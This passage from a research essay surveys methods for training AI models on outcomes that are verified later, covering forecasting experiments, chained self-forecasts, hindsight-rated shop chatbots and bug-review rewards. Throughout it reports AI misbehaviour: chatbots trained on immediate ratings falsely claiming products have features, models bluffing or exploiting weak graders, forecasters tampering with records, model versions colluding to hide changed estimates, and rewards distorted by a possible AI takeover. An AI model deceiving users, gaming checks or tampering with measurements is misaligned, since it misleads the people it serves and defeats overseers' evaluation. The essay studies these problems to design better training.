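Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the untrained version and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell, though the paper shows these gains only as curves, without exact figures. The trained models also did better on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. That test had at most 50 questions a day, and scores vary widely from day to day. One unchanged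 agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 64 out of 100 on 4 May and 29 on 5 May. Five days is a short trial, although giving the trained and untrained versions the same questions removes some of the luck.

These results show that the loop works, but it's less clear what the models learned from it. They could look up prediction markets and betting odds, so a model could improve by learning where to find other people's forecasts. Those forecasts are often very good just before an event, and doing well on a question about tomorrow's temperature depends more on finding the right weather page than on judgment.

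Even a one-day wait wasn't always long enough. Over five days, an average of 36% of the questions had no usable outcome by 20:30 the next day, and the program discarded them. That would leave roughly 320 questions a day, or about 2,600 over the whole run. Some outcomes were late, but others were missing because organisers had postponed or cancelled the event. Because those questions are discarded, a model trained this way never loses points for assuming that events go ahead as planned. Keeping the late questions for another few days would recover some of them, which Han and colleagues leave to future work.

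### Using outcomes that already exist

*Future-as-Label* avoids the wait by backtesting on old news. A language model writes a question about something expected to happen after a chosen date, using only articles published up to that date, so the wording can't give away the answer. The model in training then forecasts from the same articles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash determines the outcome from later news. The method drops questions that Gemini can't settle with confidence.

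The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more. A model that gives 0.1% to something that then happens loses 6.9 points, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. Turtel and colleagues kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, because a forecast of exactly 0% would lose infinitely many points if the event happened.

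Training Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025 lowered its Brier score on 293 later Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large, had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the model before this training gave 0.239, so most of the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation. However, as with OpenForecaster, Qwen3's original training text may already have contained some of the outcomes.

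The method lets a model train on seven months of news as fast as the hardware allows, but it works less well for longer forecasts. A clean question has to start after the model's training text ends and resolve before today. If the text ended four months ago, three-month questions can come from only one month of news, and there can be no one-year questions. Developers could get a longer stretch of history by starting with an older model, but that model would be less advanced than current ones. The questions in *Future-as-Label* covered events from a few days to several weeks ahead.

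### How AI systems do in live tournaments

Metaculus (2026) uses live questions for FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasters, so its tournaments are much less open to leakage than backtests. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its hand-picked professional forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027.

The gap between bots and professional forecasters has narrowed quickly. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of a team of leading bots with those of ten Pros on 99 questions, and hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. On a scale where zero means equal skill, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros still finished with a higher total than any individual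 bot.

An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to the public. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best AI entrant, from the start-up Preseen, came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches.

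ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

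Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer. Its stronger objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. The benchmark's market questions come from forecasting sites, and when GPT-4.5 was given the current prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse on these questions than the price they saw. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price.

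More important for delayed verification, most of these systems didn't get their skill from training on outcomes. According to Thinking Machines, the most successful approach had been to give an ordinary language model better research, and Mantic's strong Cup results in 2025 came without any extra training. Torchcast, which led an early ForecastBench ranking in July 2026, uses some models it trained itself, but a leaderboard can't separate the effect of that training from that of the rest of the system. A team could measure the effect by entering the same system twice, once with the trained model and once with the untrained one.

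Live tournaments also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that scientists don't want to wait fifty years for a result. One of Mantic's forecasters told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

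### Predicting the next prediction

Arun proposes breaking a long wait into shorter ones. In August, developers would ask Requiem to predict its own September forecast of who will win in November, instead of asking it to predict the winner.

| Date | What the model forecasts | What the developers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own forecast of 7 September | The September forecast |
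| 7 September | Its own forecast of 7 October | The October forecast |
| 7 October | Who will win the election | The result on 7 November |

Every answer now gets a reward within about a month, which is the range in which Requiem tries hard. The method is for models that Arun calls myopic fitness-seekers, which aim only to do well on whatever measure applies soon after they answer. It wouldn't help with a model that simply aims to please people, because changing the reward schedule wouldn't give that model a new motive.

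Suppose in August the model assigns equal probability to the September polls moving its forecast for one candidate to 70% or to 40%. If the August forecast is scored against the September one using the Brier score, the best August forecast is the average, 55%. If the September forecast will be an honest estimate of the candidate's chances, 55% is also the honest estimate in August. The same reasoning links September to October, and the October forecast is scored against the real result.

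Suppose the three forecasts are 55%, 70% and 80%, and the candidate wins. Scoring each forecast against the next one, and the last against the result, gives squared errors of 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.04. The August forecast is scored in September, and its score is less noisy than one based on the result. Comparing it directly with the result would have given 0.2025 after a win or 0.3025 after a defeat, depending mostly on luck.

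In August the model might foresee that it will make a mistake in September, such as overreacting to a party convention, and it would then score best by predicting the mistake. Arun answers that the September model is also trained to score well, so it has an incentive to avoid any mistake it can recognise. This assumes that the later model is at least as good at spotting the mistake as the earlier one. He would also explain the arrangement to the model, including why unbiased forecasts are its best strategy.

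Only the last comparison in the chain checks a forecast against a real outcome. If the election never took place, a model that forecast 50% every month would have a perfect record. The method can shorten the wait for an outcome, but it still needs one, so it can't help the county with the 40 bridges that no crew will ever open.

#### The comparison with temporal difference learning

The proposal closely resembles temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that improves an estimate by comparing it with the estimate one step later. The rule is

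V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the current estimate and V(s′) is the next one. Any reward received in between is r, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α is the size of the adjustment. In the election example nothing resolves between August and September, so r is 0. Later results count in full, so γ is 1. The rule becomes

V(August) ← V(August) + α[V(September) − V(August)].

If α is 0.1 and the next forecast is 70%, the August estimate rises from 55% to 56.5%. The October forecast moves toward the election result instead of toward another estimate.

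In such a chain, real results correct the latest forecasts first. If a program kept a separate estimate for each month, the first election would correct only the October estimate. The correction would reach the September estimate after a second election and the August estimate after a third. A language model uses the same parameters for every month, so it might learn faster, and developers could run thousands of chains on different questions at once. Even so, the first rewards for August forecasts would depend on September forecasts that no result had yet corrected.

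Temporal difference learning is a way to learn better estimates. Arun mainly wants to get good forecasts on request from a model that can already make them, so he thinks the method might work fairly well before any training, as long as the model understands the rewards on offer.

The essay proposes the idea but reports no experiment. Levy's success with training on market prices suggests that a forecast can be an easier target than an outcome, but those prices came from other people, and here the model supplies its own targets. FutureWorld's daily loop would suit a small test in which one copy of a model trains on seven-day forecasts scored against the outcome and another trains on chains of seven one-day steps. If the second copy's first forecasts were as accurate as the first copy's, the idea would have worked for short-range forecasts.

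### How a small bias builds up

Suppose the model has a slight preference for optimistic forecasts, worth b times the probability q that it reports, like the engineers' bonus for confident warnings. If it expects its next forecast to be m, it chooses q to maximise

−(q − m)² + bq,

leaving out a term that q can't affect. The maximum is at q = m + b/2, so the model reports b/2 more than it expects to say next time.

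The next version has the same preference, and the model's forecast takes this into account. If p is the honest probability, the last forecast before the outcome is p + b/2, the one before that is p + b, and each earlier forecast adds another b/2. The first forecast in a six-step chain is therefore p + 3b. With b = 0.1, the first forecast for a candidate with an even chance of winning is 80%. A direct six-month forecast, scored only against the result, would be 55%.

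Arun notes that under a logarithmic score the bias compounds exponentially. For the same b, though, the bias is smaller in this example. Six steps raise a 50% chance to about 64% and a 1% chance to about 1.9%, whereas under the Brier score the 1% chance rises to 31%. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes exaggerating a very small probability.

Some errors don't build up from one forecast to the next. If the model is bad at forecasting elections, its October forecast will be poor, but the earlier forecasts only predict that poor forecast and don't make it worse.

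Arun expects training to remove the accumulating kind of bias quickly, because each forecast will on average be higher than the next one and lose reward for it. The loss is small (b²/4, or 0.0025 per step when b is 0.1), but a chain of forecasts makes the error easier to detect. With a single outcome at even odds, it takes about 1,600 questions to distinguish the penalty for a 5-point exaggeration from luck. Comparing each forecast with the next one takes about 144, if forecasts typically move by 15 points from month to month. Overseers can also look for the bias themselves, since honest forecasts should not drift up or down on average.

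Another distortion appears if the model optimizes for its earlier versions' rewards as well as its own. Suppose it said 50% in September, and by October its estimate that the candidate will win has risen to 100%. If it reports 100%, the September forecast has an error of 0.25 and the October forecast has none. If it reports 75%, each forecast has an error of 0.0625, which halves the total to 0.125. A model optimizing for the whole chain would therefore report 75% and conceal half of the change in its estimate. Arun mentions collusion between versions as a possible problem and isn't sure how serious it would be. The versions wouldn't need to communicate or plan anything for this to happen, as long as the model optimized for more than its own next reward.

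### When the forecast comes before the outcome

When a system forecasts a live question, the delay before the outcome leaves time for the forecast, or the system itself, to affect the result. This can't happen in a backtest, because the outcome has already occurred.

#### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Suppose customers of a shaky bank trust a public forecaster. If the forecaster reports no risk, the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Every 10 points added to the forecast raise that chance by 4 points, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of about 17% would be accurate, since publishing it makes the chance 17%, and its expected Brier score would be 0.139. A forecast of 0% would leave the chance at 10% and have an expected score of 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. The reward therefore favours reporting no risk, even though the forecaster predicts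 a 10% chance of failure.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that an accurate forecast must exist if people's behaviour always shifts by less than the forecast does. The bank meets this condition, and 17% is the only accurate forecast, but a different forecast still earns a higher reward.

Even an accurate forecaster can do harm when several different forecasts would each come true. In Arun's example, AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will stick to cautious release schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. No company wants to be the only slow one, so the prediction comes true. Suppose a forecast of a 20% chance of a race would have calmed the companies enough to make the real chance 20%, while a forecast of 95% alarms them enough to make it 95%. The expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0475, and lower is better, so the forecaster gets more reward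 for the forecast that makes a race likely, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

One solution is to ask what would happen in a world without the forecaster. Another is to build a model that ignores its influence on other people's decisions. Arun thinks both have problems of their own and would need changes to work with his method. Developers could also keep a random selection of forecasts secret until the events are over and score only those. The scored forecasts then couldn't affect their own outcomes, but the published ones would describe what would happen if nobody read them.

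The problem gets harder if the model also acts between forecasts, for example by trading or sending messages. Developers could restrict it to forecasting, but it would then be much less useful during the months before an outcome is known.

#### Tampering with the measurement

A model can also score well by falsifying the record. If the bridge system could edit the crews' findings, it could report anything in the spring and change the records to match in the autumn. A model might also score well on a flawed measure without interfering. Arun imagines asking a model which auditing method will best catch misaligned AI systems, when developers can measure success only on systems in which they have planted faults. The model would score best by recommending a method that finds planted faults, even if it would miss real ones.

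The obvious defence is to choose questions whose outcomes are hard to fake and to keep the model away from the records. Arun also warns against using the forecasts as a training target for another system. For example, if developers trained a second model to get favourable forecasts of its results in a later audit, they would reward it for whatever makes those results look good, including tampering.

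#### Losing control of the reward

The developers must also still control the reward when the last result comes in. Suppose they ask a model whether AI systems will take control from people. If the model predicts that they will, it may also predict that those systems will hand out the later rewards, and so give the answer they would reward. That would distort every earlier forecast in the chain.

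Arun would therefore use the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such loss of control. Developers who want a warning could ask for forecasts of earlier signs, such as the first failures of the safeguards around AI systems. These signs would have to come early enough for the forecasts to be rewarded before a takeover, because the systems that had taken over could decide any later rewards.

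#### A model that doesn't expect a score

A promise to check the answer in three months works only if the model expects the check to happen. If it expects that it is in a test and no real reward will follow, it may go back to writing what looks good at the moment. If it is unsure, it does best by blending its own estimate with what an immediate grader would prefer, as the bridge system does when engineers grade unopened bridges by hunch.

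Arun replies that developers should keep their promises to models and build up a record of doing so, which would also be useful for other agreements with AI systems. Developers wouldn't have to score every forecast. He thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expected a reward only some of the time. By the arithmetic of random inspections, this works if the unscored forecasts get no grade, but not if someone grades them on impression.

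## Experiments with present facts that come to light later

When a system forecasts next winter's bridge closures, nobody knows yet which bridges will close, so the system can't be hiding the answer. Other claims are already true or false when the system makes them, but the proof comes later. A shopper finds out whether a television has the resolution they need after unpacking it, another laboratory tests whether a published effect is real by repeating the study, and a crash may reveal a bug in a program.

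These claims are closer to the case of the bridge bearings, because the model may already have the evidence. If it does, it can lie or leave something out, and a reward given after the facts come to light can penalize it for doing so. But predicting the result of an experiment the model has never seen is like a backtest, because the model has nothing to conceal.

### Rating advice before and after the consequences

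Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which a chatbot serves customers. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer. It questions the chatbot, buys one product or none, and then compares two versions of the service and picks the one it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it picks right after deciding whether to buy. Under hindsight feedback, it first learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained the chatbot on these preferences.

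They scored the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, and less if the customer pays more than necessary. They also had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. The simulated results below are for Llama-2-7B, and the human results are for Llama-3-8B, which they trained with a different algorithm.

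| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: real benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before learning the truth (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after learning the truth (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

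A benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed, since every other outcome scores 0 or more. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The benefit of 0.18 is modest, since a customer who ignores the chatbot and buys nothing gets 0, but it is much higher than −0.71.

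People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart at first and rated them differently only after learning whether the product met the requirement, as delayed verification requires. The differences are too large to be chance variation among participants, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with pre-generated answers, so it's less certain how well they carry over to other products.

In the human study, only buyers learned the truth. If a chatbot falsely says that a suitable television lacks 8K, the customer doesn't buy it and never finds out that the claim was false. This feedback therefore misses false claims that discourage a purchase, though it catches false promises. A chatbot trained on it could become too negative about products without losing any reward.

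Raters also have to wait long enough. In the paper's model, a customer gets a benefit between a lowest and a highest value at each step, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. If R is the gap between the two values, stopping after N further steps changes the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ).

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest possible total difference is 10. Stopping after 10 months could leave out up to 3.1 of that, and stopping after 50 months could leave out up to 0.05. These bounds assume that raters see every consequence until they stop.

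### Knowing that the feature is missing

A chatbot could make a false claim about a product because it misread the table. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying what the table showed about the feature the customer had asked for. When the table showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate ratings and 67.9% after. When the table didn't specify the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

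Liang and colleagues also estimated what the chatbot believed by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave each answer. They calculated 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between that probability and what the chatbot told the customer. A score near 0 means the chatbot's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and a score near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. Training on immediate ratings raised the score by 0.285. They conclude that the chatbot had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

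No forecasting experiment in the earlier sections had this kind of evidence. The models are small and old, and they "believe" a fact only in the sense that they have read it in a table, but a false answer here is dishonest as well as inaccurate. *Machine Bullshit* studies the effect of immediate ratings. Applying the same test to the hindsight-trained chatbots would show whether their better advice also came from reporting what they believed.

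### When a model supplies the consequences

Hindsight feedback doesn't require waiting if a model simulates what happens after the purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulator makes mistakes. As long as the simulator has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't influence those mistakes by misleading the customer, so it gains nothing from raising false hopes. When the chatbot's own model acted as the simulator, the real benefit was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model but far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

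Simulation is easy in the shop experiment because the experimenters generated the products and know every feature. Nobody has a complete record of the bridges' features. If a simulator included only each bridge's age and design, the system would do best to report the average for similar bridges, whatever the vibration data showed. Past win rates have the same drawback in the football experiment.

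The simulator could instead be a copy of the system with the same vibration data. If the system believes that Bridge 12 is 95% likely to be cracked, the copy simulates a crack 95% of the time, and the system's best report is 95%. The reward then favours honesty, but it can't correct the system if the 95% is wrong. It also works only if the copy's simulations reflect what it believes, so the county, unlike with real inspections, would need an honest account of the system's beliefs before training could start.

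### Research results as delayed outcomes

Scientific results are a large source of facts that come out later. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 past pairs and let it search older papers. The trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 before this training.

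To limit leakage, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after the model's cutoff of June 2024, restricted the search to papers from before that date, and left the results out of the descriptions. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of superficial features that might give the answer away, such as more complex mathematics. Over the 289 features they kept, the system averaged 81.3% accuracy when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so it seems to rely on such hints to some extent. They point out that a complicated but ineffective idea may simply be harder to recognize.

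The cleanest test used 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The comparison with human experts also used a small number of pairs. The system got 29 of 45 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22.

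Wen and colleagues trained their model to reproduce the known winners. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) instead used the results as a reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B reasoned about two ideas and named a winner, gaining 3 points if it was right and losing 3 if it was wrong, with small adjustments for format. Its accuracy on 869 test pairs rose from 25% to between 69% and 73%, depending on the version. Training it on the winners without any reasoning raised its accuracy to 77%.

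Both studies counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, but one that always chose the same idea in both orders, by a rule unrelated to which was right, would score 50%. Some of the improvement from 25% may therefore come from the model learning to be consistent.

Leakage could also have affected the main test. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of training but drew both sets from the same years, and Qwen3 may have been trained on the original papers. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 onwards, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 41% and 49%, compared with 46% for GPT-5. Because this test changed both the field and the dates, and also included near ties, it's unclear why accuracy fell. Some of these later results may also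 have been in Qwen3's training data, since the model was released in April 2025.

The reward improved the models' answers but did not keep their explanations sound. One version stopped reasoning and still received the points for format. When Mule and colleagues penalized short answers, the version repeated the same three or four sentences before naming a winner. Another gave unsupported reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Versions first trained on worked examples mostly kept their reasoning coherent.

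Results in the natural sciences seem harder to predict. On the 405 tasks in *SciPredict* (2026), models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the best agent's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.478 with the measured results of recently published experiments. Another 16 tasks in the benchmark come from unpublished laboratory work, which no model can have read about. On these, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than chance. The agents agreed more with one another than with the measurements, so training one agent on results simulated by another would probably reward some of the mistakes they share.

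Researchers have started to use simulated results in this way because real experiments are expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model proposes ways to improve other models and is rewarded according to how much a second model predicts each proposal would help. The second model starts with records of real experiments, but training later adds its own predictions to those records as if they were results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that knowledge drawn from real experiments improved such predictions, raising their rank correlation with the outcomes of new experiments by 0.27. Even with better predictions, the proposing model earns no extra reward for disclosing a flaw that the predictor has missed.

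Developers could use replications to reward that kind of candour. A model reviewing a paper may detect statistics that look suspicious, and developers could wait for another laboratory's result before grading the review. However, as *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) explains, replications are slow and costly, which is why researchers try to predict their results.

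### Bugs that no test has found

Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how this asymmetry affects a model that reviews code. The model earns a reward of b for calling a function correct, whether or not it is. It earns r for calling a function buggy only if it also gives an input on which the function fails. If a share p of the inputs it gives make the function fail, honestly reporting a bug earns pr on average, while calling the buggy function correct always earns b. Training should therefore favour honesty when pr > b.

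They tested this in seven set-ups, including two code models, a mathematics task and logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up honest in 20% or fewer of the relevant cases. No run with pr above b collapsed, but runs well below that threshold usually did. In one of the logic set-ups, they applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to a collapsed model. The probe could still identify the true answer, so the model still contained that information even though its answers no longer reflected it.

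Bottman and Oblomkov also compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that the two gave the same average reward at the start. With pr/b at 0.95, just below the threshold, all four models with real checks fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Real checks rewarded the models for getting better at proving their claims, and this improvement eventually made honesty earn more reward than bluffing.

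These checks happen immediately, but the same arithmetic suggests what waiting could add. Suppose users eventually find a share v of the bugs, and developers pay nothing for having called those functions correct. Bluffing then earns (1 − v)b on average, and honesty pays when

pr > (1 − v)b.

One of the code models started with p = 0.735. If r = b, the rewards would favour honesty for that model once users found more than 26.5% of the bugs. This extension is an inference, and it leaves out an effect that Bottman and Oblomkov measured. Many functions are correct, and rewarding the model for saying so also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct, especially early in training.

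Rewarding bug reports much more heavily isn't a safe alternative. When pr was three times b, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct. For the county, a large bonus for every confirmed crack could similarly produce false alarms about sound bridges.

### The missing experiment

In the shop example, the chatbot knows a fact, the rater learns it later, and the reward depends on what the rater has learned. To learn about the 40 bridges that nobody will open, an experiment would also need facts the rater never learns and a test of whether the model is honest about them. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that combines these features, though one may exist elsewhere.

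Existing studies cover parts of such an experiment. Liang and colleagues gave their hindsight-trained chatbot general tests of whether it made things up, and its average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Those tests didn't give the model private facts that it would profit from hiding. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gave bargaining agents private facts. The agents rarely lied outright, but they often misled the other side or withheld information. By contrast, the advisers in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) usually reported the true number plus a constant bias, which a listener who knew the bias could subtract. Both of these 2026 studies tested models without training them on facts that came out later.

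The smallest useful experiment could reuse the shop. The experimenters would divide each product's eight features into four that customers later discover and four they never discover. They would start with a chatbot that had already learned from immediate ratings to make false claims, and continue its training in four ways.

| Training | Features that come to light | Features that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
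| Immediate ratings only | Rated at once | Rated at once |
| Delayed ratings, hidden features ungraded | Rated once the truth is out | Not rated |
| Delayed ratings, hidden features graded on impression | Rated once the truth is out | Rated at once |
| Truth about everything | Rated once the truth is out | Rated once the truth is out |

The main result would be how often each chatbot claims that a hidden feature is present when the table shows it is missing. If false claims about hidden features fell when those features went ungraded, honesty would have spread to them from the features customers discover. Grading hidden features on impression is like having the county's engineers grade the unopened bridges by hunch. Under that grading, an evaluation simulator would tell the truth about the features customers discover and keep lying about the rest. A second run with the two groups of features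 swapped would rule out the possibility that some features are easier to be honest about.

The test should also ask each question twice, once with a note that the customer will eventually find out and once with a note that they never will. A model that reports what it believes would give the same answer both times. The experimenters could use a neutral question to check that the model had read the table correctly, much as Ren and colleagues did. They should count evasive answers separately from lies. With 1,200 test questions per chatbot, as in the original study, a difference between 12% and 17% false claims would be about 3.5 times its standard error. Each kind of training would still need several runs, because chance affects training too.

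The truth might also come out only some of the time, even for the four features that customers can discover. Suppose a false promise earns 1 point if nobody finds out and loses F points if someone does, while an honest "no" earns 0. If the truth comes out with probability s, honesty pays when

(1 − s) − sF < 0, or s > 1/(1 + F).

With F = 1, the truth has to come to light more than half the time, and with F = 9, more than a tenth of the time. In practice, a severe penalty may not make up for rare checks. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), randomly auditing a third of individual answers failed to stop models from exploiting a weak grader. That experiment divided rewards by their spread during training, which weakens heavy penalties. The shop experiment should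 avoid dividing rewards this way and try several values of s.

The checks should also be random. When auditors in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* picked the most suspicious answers, some answers clustered just below the level that triggered an audit. It may also help to check often at first and less often later. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, models that began with a large reward for honest answers stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was reduced. Models trained with the smaller reward from the start dropped to between 4% and 15% honest, and none ended above 47%.

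The experiment needs only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 10,000 training comparisons. Its main weakness is that the chatbot can read each fact from a table, so honesty requires little more than copying. A harder version would simulate the bridges themselves, with planted cracks that show up only as patterns in the vibration data. The chatbot would have to work out which bearings had cracked, and the experimenters could check its reports against the truth even for bridges that no simulated crew ever opened.

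## Whether forecasting training improves answers to other questions

The shop experiment would test whether honesty about facts that customers discover extends to facts they never discover. An easier test is to train a model on forecasts and then ask it ordinary factual questions. If the training teaches a general habit of reporting what the model believes, its answers to those questions should change too.

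### Calibration on factual and science questions

The developers of OpenForecaster 8B, the small model trained on questions drawn from the news, ran this test on SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The model answered without news excerpts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that the forecasting training improved calibration on all three benchmarks. It shows the improvements in a chart but doesn't discuss their size, so it is less clear how much they matter.

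The model's calibration may have improved because its confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, or only because the scores are lower. Suppose a model answers 10% of one benchmark's questions correctly while stating 70% confidence, and 60% of another's while stating 90%. If training only lowered every confidence score by 25 points, the gaps between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 60 and 30 points to 35 and 5. Calibration would improve on both benchmarks, but the scores would be no better at showing which answers are likely to be wrong.

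Training on hard questions could easily teach a model to state lower confidence, because a model that starts out overconfident on them can gain a lot of reward just by doing so. In one of the team's experiments, the questions were hard enough that Qwen3-8B answered only 19.3% of the validation set correctly before training and 22.4% after.

AUROC can separate the two explanations. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subtracting 25 points from every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

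### How a low confidence becomes "I do not know"

An earlier workshop version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* claimed that the training reduced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) on SimpleQA, though the abstract gives no figure. The abstract of *Curating the Future*, the team's 2026 conference version, claims that calibration improves on unrelated benchmarks but doesn't mention hallucinations.

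A better-calibrated model can still give a false answer, but with a more suitable probability. To reduce hallucinations, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests a rule that developers can add afterwards, which replaces an answer with "I do not know" if its stated probability is below 10%.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions. It states 5% confidence in 600 answers, of which 30 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 400, of which 160 are right. The rule replaces the 600 5%-confidence answers, which reduces wrong answers from 810 to 240 and right answers from 190 to 160.

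Now suppose the model gives the same answers but states 19% confidence in all of them. It is still perfectly calibrated, since 190 of the 1,000 answers are right, but the rule never applies and all 810 wrong answers remain. For the rule to work, the model's stated confidence must differ between right and wrong answers, as well as match its accuracy on average.

The cutoff depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, answering at confidence p is worth

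p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive when p > c/(1 + c). A 10% cutoff makes sense if a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the cutoff should be 50%, and the model in the example should answer none of the questions.

### Where transfer stops within forecasting

Training on one kind of forecast doesn't always improve another. The OpenForecaster team trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions. The free-form questions came from Forbes articles, and the yes-or-no questions came from the prediction site Manifold.

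| Training questions | Brier-style score on free-form questions (higher is better) | Forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

One possible reason is that a low number means different things in the two formats. A model that has no idea who will become prime minister can name someone and state a confidence of 5%. But if it has no idea whether a bill will pass, it shouldn't say 5%, because that means it is almost certain the bill will fail. A model that had learned to say 10% whenever it was unsure would get an average Brier score of 0.41 on yes-or-no questions with even odds, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% (lower is better). This explanation is an inference, and the experiment doesn't test it separately, because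 the two question sets also differ in source and subject. The Manifold questions span five years, so Qwen3's original training text may have covered many of the events.

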